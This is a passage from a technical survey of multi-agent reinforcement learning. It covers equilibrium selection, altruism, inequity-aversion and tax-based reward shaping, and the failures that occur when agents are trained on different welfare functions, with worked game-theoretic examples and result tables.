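The algorithm in *Solving Stochastic Games* (Mac Dermed and Isbell, 2009) keeps, for each state, the whole set of payoff vectors that some equilibrium can achieve. It starts from sets that are too large and repeatedly removes vectors that the agents cannot reach or would not stick to. It uses a bargaining solution to choose a point from the starting state's set only after this pruning is finished.

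In their Breakup Game, two agents take turns to pass or exit. The payoffs are (1, −2) if agent 1 exits and (2, −1) if agent 2 does, with γ = 0.9. From agent 1's turn, the achievable payoffs form a triangle with corners (1, −2), (1.8, −0.9) and (1, −0.5). Maximizing the sum selects the second corner, and maximin selects the third. If a plan sometimes requires agent 2 to exit, agent 1 enforces it by threatening to exit at once if agent 2 passes instead. Agent 2's payoff would then be −1.8 rather than −1.

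The algorithm guarantees an approximate equilibrium that no exact equilibrium Pareto-dominates, and the designer can choose the bargaining solution. But the agents need to communicate and remember who has defected, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Selection without a selector

Other researchers have looked for learning rules that lead separate agents to a good equilibrium by themselves. If a rule keeps choosing a worse equilibrium, the losses add up. For example, two hunters who pick hare (a total payoff of 6) over stag (a total payoff of 8) one time in ten lose an average of 0.2 per round for as long as they play. *DICE* (2026) makes the same point about groups of language models that persistently settle on the worse of two equilibria.

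Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended several older rules from matrix games to Markov games by applying them to the Q-values in each state. One is log-linear learning, in which a randomly chosen agent revises its action and usually picks the one that gives it the highest payoff. Mistakes that lower its payoff more are less likely. The rule works in potential games, where a change in one agent's action changes a single function, the potential, by exactly as much as it changes that agent's payoff. As mistakes become rarer, play concentrates on the outcome with the highest potential.

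The equilibrium with the highest potential can have lower welfare than another equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt where each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare, a hunter loses 1 by switching alone from the stag equilibrium and 2 by switching alone from the hare equilibrium. Hare therefore has the higher potential, and log-linear learning selects it. Zhang and colleagues found the same in a two-stage version, where hunting stag throughout gave each hunter 3.75 and hunting hare gave each 1.

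A second rule gives each agent a mood. Content agents mostly repeat their last action, while discontent agents try actions at random. With rewards r between 0 and 1, a discontent agent becomes content with probability ε^(1−r), where ε is small. The probability that n discontent agents all become content at once is therefore ε^(n−S), where S is the sum of their rewards, so the agents settle most easily on outcomes with a high total reward. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs divided by 5 and ε = 0.01, this probability is about 0.025 after mutual cooperation and 0.0006 after mutual defection. The rule selects the outcome with the highest sum, even if that outcome is not an equilibrium, and a related rule selects the pure equilibrium with the highest sum. Zhang and colleagues call these outcomes "Pareto optimal", but maximising the sum is a stronger property. Their guarantees hold only in the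 long run and give no rate of convergence.

In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) had agents broadcast their moods as single-bit messages. Each agent tries a random strategy for a while, estimates its own value and checks whether any other strategy would have gained it more than a set tolerance. If so, it broadcasts a 0. Otherwise it broadcasts a 1 with a probability that rises with its value, chosen so that unanimous 1s are most likely for the equilibrium with the highest welfare. Each agent then commits to the strategy it played most often when everyone sent a 1. The welfare function can be the sum or the product of the agents' values. For games with a single state, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin also cite a rule by Yang and Wu (2025) that selects equilibria by the smallest utility.

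The tolerance sets how much self-interest the agents give up. In chicken, a driver gains 1 by going straight when the other swerves, so with a tolerance slightly above 1, mutual swerving counts as stable and has the highest sum of payoffs. With no tolerance, the two pure equilibria tie at 9, and the method's guarantee does not cover ties because the agents might commit to different equilibria.

Kiremitci and colleagues proved that the welfare lost grows logarithmically with time, plus a term proportional to time that comes from exploration. In their tests with three agents, three states and three actions, the committed strategies approached the best equilibrium under both functions. This took a million exploration phases for 19,683 joint strategies, or about 50 for each, so larger games seem impractical without a more efficient search. They also showed that an agent can increase its own weight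 in the welfare function by changing one parameter of its signal, which gives a self-interested agent a strong incentive to do so. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) adapts the method to matrix games in which messages arrive late or not at all.

Agents can also coordinate through a public signal instead of a mediator. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014), agents compete for a limited number of radio channels and learn who should transmit for each value of the signal. They reach an efficient correlated equilibrium, and the allocation becomes fairer as the number of signal values grows, because different agents transmit under different values. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) gives a learning rule for agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. Under this rule, they spend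 most of the time playing a coarse correlated equilibrium that maximises the sum of their payoffs.

Another approach limits each agent's swap regret, which is what the agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. If every agent's average swap regret goes to zero, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but not necessarily a good equilibrium. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains neural networks to maximise the sum of the agents' rewards, with a penalty to keep each agent's estimated regret below a limit. The agents reached the stag equilibrium in a repeated Stag Hunt. In Harvest, they collected a total reward of 134, against 117 for MAPPO, but MAPPO's rewards were more equal, with a Gini index of 0.18 compared with 0.26.

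Lee and colleagues argue that limiting each agent's regret also makes outcomes fairer, because an agent that always yields would have high regret. This is wrong for exact equilibria. In chicken, a driver who always swerves against one who always goes straight gets 2 and would get 0 by going straight, so the swerving driver has no regret. The method is designed to maximize the sum of payoffs, and any gain in equality must have another cause.

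*Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) gives computational lower bounds on the number of rounds no-regret learners need to reach a near-optimal equilibrium. These bounds hold even if the learners know the whole game and can coordinate fully.

### Kant-Q

In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) target the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, in which each agent plays the action it would want everyone to play. They drop the requirement that no agent can gain by deviating alone. The method applies to symmetric games, where all agents have the same actions and their payoffs do not depend on who they are.

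Each agent keeps a Q-table with one entry per state and action, which estimates the agent's own value if everybody takes that action. After each step, the agent observes only its own reward, the next state and whether all agents took the same action. It updates the table only if they did. These updates are the same as those of a single agent choosing one action for the whole group, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning applies.

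In chicken, the method compares 6 for both drivers swerving with 0 for both going straight and selects swerving, which gives each driver more than any symmetric correlated equilibrium does. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate, while independent Q-learners learned to defect.

The other test was a simulated lake fishery whose stock doubles each month up to a limit. With both 5 and 200 agents, Kant-Q kept the stock from collapsing for all 12 months, and every agent caught 120 tons. Five Q-learners trained on the average reward caught an average of 113 tons each at their best setting, but divided the catch unequally. Kant-Q's success depended on a shared random seed that made all agents explore the same action at the same time. When five agents explored separately, they all tried a given action that none of them currently favoured only about once in a million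 visits, and the stock collapsed after 5.4 months on average.

Since everyone acts alike, all agents have the same expected payoff, and the same common action maximises the sum, the minimum and the product. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove Pareto-optimality only relative to other pure outcomes, and only for games in which each agent always prefers the others to choose actions nearer one end of a common scale, as with cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even in these games, randomising can be better for everyone. For example, when the temptation payoff is 7, occasional defection raises both agents' payoffs above the 3 they get from mutual cooperation.

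In games that need a division of labour, the method can fail completely. For example, the equal-stakes Bach or Stravinsky game is symmetric if its actions are "my favourite" and "your favourite", but two friends who choose the same action then go to different concerts and get nothing.

Kant-Q also has no defence against an agent that always defects. A Kant-Q agent facing one never sees a step on which both cooperate, so it never updates its value for cooperation, and whether it keeps cooperating depends on its initial table. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having the agent test whether the others reason the same way and switch to ordinary self-interested play if they do not.

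## Putting welfare into the rewards of self-interested agents

Choosing among a game's equilibria can never produce more welfare than the best of them. A designer who controls the rewards can change the game by adding part of the welfare function to each agent's reward. Each agent still learns to maximize its own reward, but outcomes that were unstable in the original game may become equilibria.

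### The altruism weight

The simplest change is to add a share of the other agent's payoff. Two agents then maximise

U_1 = V_1 + w V_2 and U_2 = V_2 + w V_1,

where w is the altruism weight. With w = 0 they are selfish, and with w = 1 both maximise the sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets R + wR by cooperating and T + wS by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

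w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

The numerator is what a defector gains and the denominator is what the other agent loses. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the threshold is 2/3. If T rises to 7, the threshold is 4/3, and each agent would have to value the other's payoff above its own. The threshold exceeds 1 exactly when T + S is greater than 2R, which is when exploitation gives a higher total payoff than mutual cooperation. In chicken, a driver who goes straight against a swerving driver gains 1 while the other loses 4, so a weight of 1/4 is enough to make mutual swerving stable.

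An agent facing a defector gets S + wT by cooperating and P + wP by defecting, so mutual defection stops being an equilibrium once w exceeds (P − S)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs, this threshold is 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does better by doing the opposite of the other, so in the only pure equilibria one agent defects and the other cooperates. Moderate altruism can move the pair from (1, 1) to (5, 0), which raises the sum of payoffs from 2 to 5 but lowers the minimum payoff from 1 to 0.

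In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Altruism cannot remove the hare equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag alone doesn't help the partner, who gets 3 either way. But altruism does make stag less risky. For a selfish hunter, stag is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates with probability above 2/3, and at w = 1 this threshold falls to 1/3.

### Proportional fairness and the effect of adding a constant

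Xu and colleagues, in their paper on altruism in mixed-motive games, apply the same idea to the logarithms of payoffs, so that agent 1 maximises log V_1 + w log V_2. At w = 1 this is the logarithm of Nash welfare. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if (1 + w) log R is at least log T + w log S, or

w ≥ log(T/R)/log(R/S).

The logarithm is defined only for positive payoffs, so this example uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. The table gives both thresholds for this game and for the same game with 10 added to every payoff.

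| | Plain payoffs | Logarithms | Plain, 10 added | Logarithms, 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium from | 1 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Mutual defection stops being one above | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Adding a constant to the payoffs leaves the plain thresholds unchanged, because they depend on differences between payoffs, but it changes the logarithmic ones, which depend on ratios. In the original game, a defector multiplies its own payoff by 1.67 and divides the other's by 3, so even a modest concern for the other outweighs the gain. With 10 added, it multiplies its own payoff by 1.15 and divides the other's by 1.18, so the two proportional changes are nearly equal in size. As the constant grows, the logarithm becomes almost a straight line over the relevant range, and the logarithmic threshold approaches the plain one.

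The constant can reverse an agent's behaviour. At w = 0.6, an agent that uses logarithms in the original game cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. Adding 10 to every payoff makes the same agent defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

The formal definition in Xu and colleagues subtracts the smallest possible payoff before taking the logarithm, but their derivation of the threshold does not. Subtracting it in the derivation too would cancel any constant added to the payoffs. It would also make the exploited agent's payoff zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Any positive altruism weight would then make cooperation stable in every dilemma, so the threshold could not distinguish one dilemma from another.

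### Altruism weights in CleanUp

For longer games, Xu and colleagues replace payoffs with values. Agent i follows a policy gradient that weights its own advantage by 1/V_i and each other agent j's advantage by w/V_j, where V_i is agent i's value. They tested several settings of w in CleanUp, a game in which apples grow only if some of the seven agents clean a river.

With Fair MAPPO, the total harvest was highest at w = 0.7 and lowest at w = 1, where credit assignment is hardest. It was also lower at w = 0.2, where the agents had little reason to coordinate their cleaning. The Gini index stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every weight. Fair MAA2C, a simpler method that applies the gradient directly, did best on both measures at w = 0.5, but its harvest dropped sharply several times during training, so the ranking of its weights is unreliable.

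The threshold formula applies to a two-agent matrix game, so these experiments do not test it. A high weight strengthens the incentive to clean but adds noise, and the best weight depends on both effects. Xu and colleagues concede that apples grew back too fast for seven agents to create real scarcity.

### Guilt and envy

An altruism weight applies equally to a partner who is far ahead and one who is far behind. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a reward that depends on who is ahead, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to learning agents:

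U_i = V_i − (b/(n − 1)) Σ max(V_j − V_i, 0) − (g/(n − 1)) Σ max(V_i − V_j, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents. The weight b penalises an agent for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and g penalises it for being ahead, which they liken to guilt.

With two agents, the formula acts as an altruism weight that is positive when an agent is ahead and negative when it is behind. When agent 1 is ahead, U_1 = (1 − g)V_1 + gV_2, which is equivalent to an altruism weight of g/(1 − g). When it is behind, U_1 = (1 + b)V_1 − bV_2, and it will give up some of its own payoff to make agent 2 worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 1, guilt makes mutual cooperation stable if g is at least (T − R)/(T − S) = 1/2, which corresponds to an altruism weight of w = 1. Mutual defection always remains an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperating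 alone gets a lower payoff and also suffers from envy.

A game with many steps needs one more device. Two agents that take turns eating apples look unequal at every single step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time,

e_i(t) = γλ e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t),

and subtract the penalties for gaps between these totals from each step's reward. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an apple counts for about a third of its value after ten steps. Two agents that alternate then have totals of about 4.85 and 4.32, so the remaining penalty is small.

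Groups of five agents played CleanUp and Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave some uneaten. An agent could also fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Guilt worked well in CleanUp. Two of the five agents consistently cleaned the river, because the quickest way for an agent that is ahead to close the gap is to help the others get more apples. Envy did not help in CleanUp, because fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

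In Harvest, by contrast, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could keep the whole group's harvest sustainable by fining those who ate too much. However, each fine destroyed as much reward as 51 apples provided, and fines used up much of what the group gained.

Both penalties stopped working when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. This supports their explanation that the penalties help with learning as well as with incentives. The worst effects of overeating come much later, when the learner can hardly connect them to its actions, while a penalty for being ahead arrives immediately.

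Two smaller games show that envy can be harmful. With two players in separate rooms, guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own apples, while envious agents pressed one that removed the other player's apples, although they gained nothing by it. No welfare function that satisfies Pareto would rank this removal as an improvement, so agents with a positive b can act against the objective they are supposed to serve.

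### Agents with unequal opportunities

A gap in rewards is a sign of bad behaviour only if equal behaviour would have produced equal rewards. *Fairness over Equality* gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison and agent 2 gets five years added to every sentence because of a previous conviction.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
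| **Defect** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Agent 2 is behind by 5 if both agents cooperate, but by only 2 if it defects alone. Defecting therefore reduces its envy penalty by 3b and brings its total gain to 1 + 3b, which makes defection more tempting than it is for a purely selfish agent, who gains only 1. Without the extra five years, defecting alone would have put agent 2 ahead and triggered guilt instead.

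Social value orientation, a related method that takes its name from social psychology, has the same weakness. It computes the angle

θ_i = arctan(others' average running total / agent i's running total)

and subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between θ_i and a target. A target of 45 degrees stands for equality. If an agent has 4 and the others average 1, its angle is about 14 degrees and the method penalises a difference of 31 degrees, whether the agent took more than its share or is simply better at collecting. Negative rewards cause further confusion, because an agent with 1 among others with −1 has the same angle, −45 degrees, as an agent with −1 among others with 1.

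*Fairness over Equality* proposes three corrections. The first rescales each agent's running total so that 0 is the lowest total that agent has had so far and 1 is the highest. In the prison example, mutual cooperation then gives both agents 2/3, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting alone now puts agent 2 ahead by 1, and a guilt weight of at least 1 makes cooperation stable for both. The second correction multiplies each agent's penalty weights by a factor that increases with the agent's influence on the environment. The third lets agents estimate each other's totals from messages passed by those they can see, so no agent needs constant access to everyone's rewards.

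One test was Coins, a game in which two agents, each with its own colour, collect coins of both colours. An agent gains reward from any coin it takes, but in the standard version, taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's reward by twice as much. Selfish learners took every coin they could and had an average return of about zero. When one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, and the corrected form of inequity aversion taught both agents to keep to their own colour.

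The failures were more striking in Harvest, where half of the ten agents earned 1.5 per apple and half earned 0.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, the low earners singled out high earners to zap, because temporarily removing them narrowed the gap. The corrected methods eliminated both patterns.

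The experiments introduced all three corrections together, so they do not show which one mattered most. The designers also had to set the agent-specific factors beforehand, and for inequity aversion these ranged from 4 to 13.5. A more basic worry is that measuring agents against their own ranges can make an exploited agent look well off. If others have always exploited it, it has never had a high total, so a small reward can put it near the top of its range. In Harvest, this measure also gives low earners no claim to compensation for their lower reward per apple. That may be right if the aim is to detect defection, but it is a poor way to pursue maximin welfare.

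### Altruism and fairness in one reward

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combine the two motives. For two agents, their reward is

U_1 = (a V_1^ρ + (1 − a) V_2^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter a sets how selfish the agent is. The parameter ρ sets its concern for equality, and for positive payoffs this is alpha-fairness with unequal weights and α = 1 − ρ. (Wei and colleagues write that agents ignore inequality at ρ = 0, but this is true at ρ = 1, where the formula is a plain weighted average.)

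The preferred setting in CleanUp was a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. When both agents have the same payoff, the altruism weight is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so each agent gives the other's payoff more weight than its own. The weight falls to about 0.8 if the other's payoff is four times as large, and rises to about 7 if it is a quarter as large. Unlike an envious agent, an agent with this reward never gains by harming the other. The formula applies to future returns, not to rewards already collected.

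The main test had two agents and a cleaning tool that failed half the time. Wei and colleagues compared their method with three others over ten runs each.

| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 0.31 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 | 0.18 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 0.12 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 |

The agents trained on the average reward cleaned almost as much in total as those trained on the combined reward, but one agent did all the cleaning. Under the combined reward, the agents shared the work less reliably when cleaning was easy. With a tool that always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of the ten runs.

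Varying the parameters separated the effects of altruism and fairness. Making the agents less selfish increased cleaning until a became very small, at which point both rewards and work became unequal. Lowering ρ made rewards and work more equal but hardly changed the amount of cleaning. In Harvest, most of the improvement came from altruism, and fairness added little. The combined reward also did best there, with 0.72 per step against 0.58 for the average reward, though that comparison used a single random seed.

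### Altruism can stabilise bad outcomes

More altruism does not always lead to better equilibria. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies agents who minimise their own cost plus w times everyone else's. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total.

In a small case of one of their examples, two agents each choose between a cheap facility that costs 1 and an expensive one that costs 4, and they split the cost if they choose the same one. If both use the expensive facility, each pays 2, and a selfish agent would switch to the cheap one and pay 1. But switching would leave its partner paying 4 alone. An agent that gives its partner's cost a weight of w = 1/2 therefore has no reason to switch, since staying counts as 2 + 2/2 = 3 and switching as 1 + 4/2 = 3. Two such altruistic agents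 stay at a total cost of 4, four times what they would pay by sharing the cheap facility. With selfish agents, the worst equilibrium of such a two-agent game costs at most twice the optimum.

The general bound for n agents is n/(1 − w), which grows without limit as w approaches 1. The bound on the best equilibrium falls as w increases. The table shows how the bounds in Chen and colleagues' paper change with w, including results they cite from earlier work. In congestion games, a resource such as a road becomes slower as more agents use it.

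| Upper bound on total cost relative to the optimum | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing, ten agents, worst equilibrium | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Cost sharing, ten agents, best equilibrium | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Linear congestion, worst equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion, best equilibrium | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Congestion with one resource per agent and the same choices for all, worst pure equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

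The last row shows that the effect depends on the game. Chen and colleagues also prove that in a class of games that includes some facility-location problems, welfare in the worst equilibrium can be half of the best possible at any level of altruism. They explain the harmful cases by noting that one agent's switch can affect many others. An altruist considers these effects and so has fewer reasons to move, which makes both good and bad outcomes more stable. Agents that fully share an objective also get stuck when improving it would require several of them to change at once.

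These are worst cases over whole classes of games, and a learning process may rarely reach them. But they mean a designer cannot assume that raising w will give a result at least as good as before.

### Altruists among selfish agents

So far, every agent has had the altered reward. If only one has it, that agent may do badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, an agent with w = 2/3 that faces a defector values cooperation at 0 + (2/3) × 5 = 3.33 and defection at 1 + 2/3 = 1.67, so it keeps cooperating and gets 0 while the defector gets 5. Any weight high enough to make mutual cooperation stable in this game also makes the agent cooperate with defectors.

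Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since guilt sustained cooperation only when most agents in the group were guilty. A guilty agent stops cleaning for others' benefit only when it falls behind, and by then a free rider has already gained. Envious agents are better protected, but fines reduce their reward.

In *Socially-Aware Multiagent Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues let the weight adapt. Each agent maximises (1 − m) times its own payoff plus m times the average of both agents' payoffs. It raises m when its payoff is above that average and lowers m when it is below. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation is stable if both agents have m above 0.8, which corresponds to w = 2/3, and mutual defection is stable if both have m below 0.4. A cooperator facing a defector gets 0, which is below the average of 2.5, so its m falls until it defects too.

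This protects the agent, but two such agents that start with low values of m end up in mutual defection. Like inequity aversion, the rule also treats earning less than the other agent as evidence of exploitation. In the asymmetric dilemma where mutual cooperation gives payoffs of (8, 3), agent 2 would become less and less altruistic and eventually defect, even if agent 1 always cooperated.

A different safeguard is to make joining a cooperative group worthwhile. *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, describes a scheme in which agents may choose to join a federation that trains one shared policy on the average reward and another on equality. Members' own policies move towards these two as they learn. Agents that stayed out earned less, which suggests that selfish agents might join voluntarily. However, part of this shortfall may come from the published algorithm, in which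 only members keep the policy update from each round, so an outsider with its own training procedure could do better.

### Taxes and learned payments

A planner with authority over the agents' incomes can avoid exploitation, because nobody can opt out. Suppose it taxes every payoff at rate t and divides the proceeds equally between two agents. Each agent then keeps

(1 − t)V_i + t(V_1 + V_2)/2,

which is the formula of Li and colleagues with a fixed weight. A selfish agent under this tax behaves like an untaxed agent with an altruism weight of t/(2 − t). Reaching the threshold of 2/3 in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma takes a tax of 80 percent. In larger groups each agent gets back a smaller part of the tax, and with ten agents the same rate corresponds to a weight of only 0.29 on each of the others.

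A fine on defection works more precisely than a tax. Any fine above 2 makes cooperation the better action against both a cooperator and a defector, and then nobody has to pay it. But the planner must be able to recognise defection to impose a fine, whereas it only needs to observe payoffs to levy a tax.

*The AI Economist* (2020) trained such a planner in a simulated economy whose workers were themselves reinforcement learners. It compared the planner's tax schedule with a free market, a version of the United States federal income tax and a schedule derived from the work of economist Emmanuel Saez, scoring each by equality multiplied by productivity. The learned schedule scored 16 percent higher than the Saez schedule, which came second. Under the learned schedule, equality was 47 percent higher and productivity 11 percent lower than in the free market, so their product was about 31 percent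 higher. All three tax schedules reduced productivity, but the learned one reduced it least.

The product of equality and productivity is itself a welfare function, and its properties depend on how one measures equality. If the measure is a rescaled Gini index that falls to zero when one agent has everything, as in Wei and colleagues, extra income for the richest agent leaves the product unchanged. For two agents, incomes of (2, 10) and (2, 20) both give a product of 4. A planner with this objective would be indifferent to a tax that destroyed part of the richest agent's income without helping anyone, as long as that agent remained the richest.

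The planner can also learn how agents should share their rewards. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues use learned weights to mix agents' losses, so that each agent bears part of the others' losses. The mixing leaves the total loss unchanged.

This limits what sharing can achieve. In one of their games, agent i chooses an effort x_i between 0 and 1, and agent 1's loss is x_1² + (x_2 − 1)². Agent 2's loss is the same with the roles reversed. Selfish agents choose zero effort, and the lowest total loss is at one half each. Now let agent 1 bear a share p of its own loss and q of agent 2's, while agent 2 bears the rest. The agents then choose

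x_1 = q/(p + q) and x_2 = (1 − p)/(2 − p − q).

If q is below p, neither effort exceeds one half, and if q is above p, neither effort is less than one half. So no way of sharing losses can lead one agent to choose an effort of 0.25 and the other 0.75, even if the planner has a good reason to want that division. Kwon and colleagues prove that every pair of efforts becomes attainable if the system may discard part of the losses. When all agents have the same objective, sharing a fixed total changes nothing, because any weighted average of identical losses is the same loss.

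They also tried learned sharing on a small road network with four drivers, where opening a connecting road raises selfish drivers' average commute from 65 to 80 minutes. The planner's objective was total commute time, inequality between drivers, the two combined, or carbon dioxide emissions. Training usually did best on the quantity it targeted, but commute time was lower when the objective also included inequality. As with the apple harvest under Nash welfare, agents came closer to the utilitarian optimum when training did not target the sum alone.

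## When agents are trained on different welfare functions

A designer who controls every agent's reward can pick one welfare function for all of them, but developers who work separately may pick different ones. Suppose one company trains an agent on the utilitarian sum, another trains one on maximin welfare, and the two meet in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. The first agent goes to the Bach concert, where the payoffs would be (4, 1) if both attended, and the second goes to the Stravinsky concert, where they would be (2, 2). Both get nothing, although each would have done what its developer wanted with a partner from its own company. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

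### Disagreement without defection

An agent that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains at its partner's expense, getting 5 instead of 3. The usual remedy is to threaten to take away that gain. When the agents fail to meet, there is no gain to take away, because each would get more by going to the other's concert.

Agents can also fail to coordinate when neither favours itself. Suppose agent 1, which prefers Bach, trains on maximin, and agent 2, which prefers Stravinsky, trains on the sum. Agent 1 then goes to the Stravinsky concert and agent 2 to the Bach concert, so each attends the concert the other prefers and both get nothing.

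Neither agent is maximising its own welfare function given what the other does. If the partner is at the Stravinsky concert, going there too gives a sum of 4 and going to Bach gives a sum of 0. The utilitarian agent goes to Bach anyway because it learned its part of one joint plan, while its new partner learned its part of another. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, the sum, maximin and Nash welfare all select mutual cooperation, so the agents' plans would be compatible whichever of these functions each developer chose.

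### Four environments and two learning methods

Stastny and colleagues tested this contrast in four environments:

- The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma with one obvious way to cooperate.
- The Coin Game, the standard version of Coins, is also a social dilemma, in which cooperating means leaving coins of the other agent's colour alone.
- The iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game is a bargaining problem and not a social dilemma, since no agent can gain by missing the other.
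- The asymmetric Coin Game is both. Two coins appear at a time. The agents can take the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the agent of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin", and it does so alone. Always taking the cooperation coin maximises the sum, while a function that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent take a disagreement coin now and then.

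One of the learning methods, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adds a term to an agent's ordinary policy gradient to account for how the update will change the partner's next learning step. The agent therefore steers its partner's learning as well. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so the researchers sorted its trained policies by the welfare function their outcomes came closest to maximising.

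The other method takes a welfare function as an input. It extends approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Lerer and Peysakhovich designed in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) for games where no single move counts as "defect". The agent learns a cooperative policy for both players and a separate punishment policy. During play it keeps a running debit. At each step it adds the partner's reward minus the reward the partner would have got from the cooperative action. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent punishes for long enough to cancel the partner's gain, then goes back to cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone defection adds 2 to the debit. Each round of punishment lowers the partner's payoff by at least 2, from 3 to 1 or less, so any punishment longer than one round makes defection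 unprofitable.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained the cooperative policy to maximise the sum of the players' rewards. Stastny and colleagues (2021) allowed any welfare function w and called the result amTFT(w). They also changed the punishment policy from a selfish one to one that minimises the partner's reward. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, had already proposed a related method in which an agent punishes a partner that departs from a chosen welfare function while the agents are still learning. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, w was either the sum or the sum minus a penalty for inequality, called the penalised sum below. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the penalised sum selects the Stravinsky concert, as maximin does.

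### Scoring agents that pursue different aims

Comparing the environments requires a measure of success, but any single welfare function would favor agents trained to maximize it. A pair that always goes to the Stravinsky concert scores only 4 out of a possible 5 by the sum, and a pair that always goes to Bach scores 1 out of a possible 2 by the minimum. Yet each pair cooperates perfectly by the welfare function it was trained on.

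The researchers therefore scored each outcome by every function in the experiment and kept the best result:

score = max over w of (w(outcome) − w(failure)) / (best possible w − w(failure)).

Here "failure" means the outcome when cooperation breaks down, such as (0, 0). With the sum and maximin as the two functions, meeting at either concert scores 1 and missing each other scores 0. A fair coin toss between the concerts gives (3, 1.5), which is 90 percent of the best sum and 75 percent of the best minimum, so it scores 0.9, the higher of the two. It would have scored 1 if the set had included Nash welfare, so the score depends on which functions the researchers count as acceptable. The score is also 1 when one agent gives in to the other, so it measures waste but not which agent gives way to avoid it.

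### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play pairs agents that trained together, and cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. In the two social dilemmas, agents mostly still cooperated in cross-play. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the separately trained agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones.

The published paper shows most of this only in charts. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives exact payoffs for the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, averaged over 40 runs.

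| Agents | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both on the sum, self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both on the sum, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both on the penalised sum, self-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, both on the penalised sum, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one on each, cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 |

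The last row was the same whichever agent had which function. amTFT fails completely because the debit never rises. If agent 1 waits at the Bach concert while agent 2 is at the other concert, agent 2 gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by cooperating, which counts as a loss of 1 rather than a gain. Agent 1 therefore does not punish, and amTFT gives it no other response, so it keeps going to Bach.

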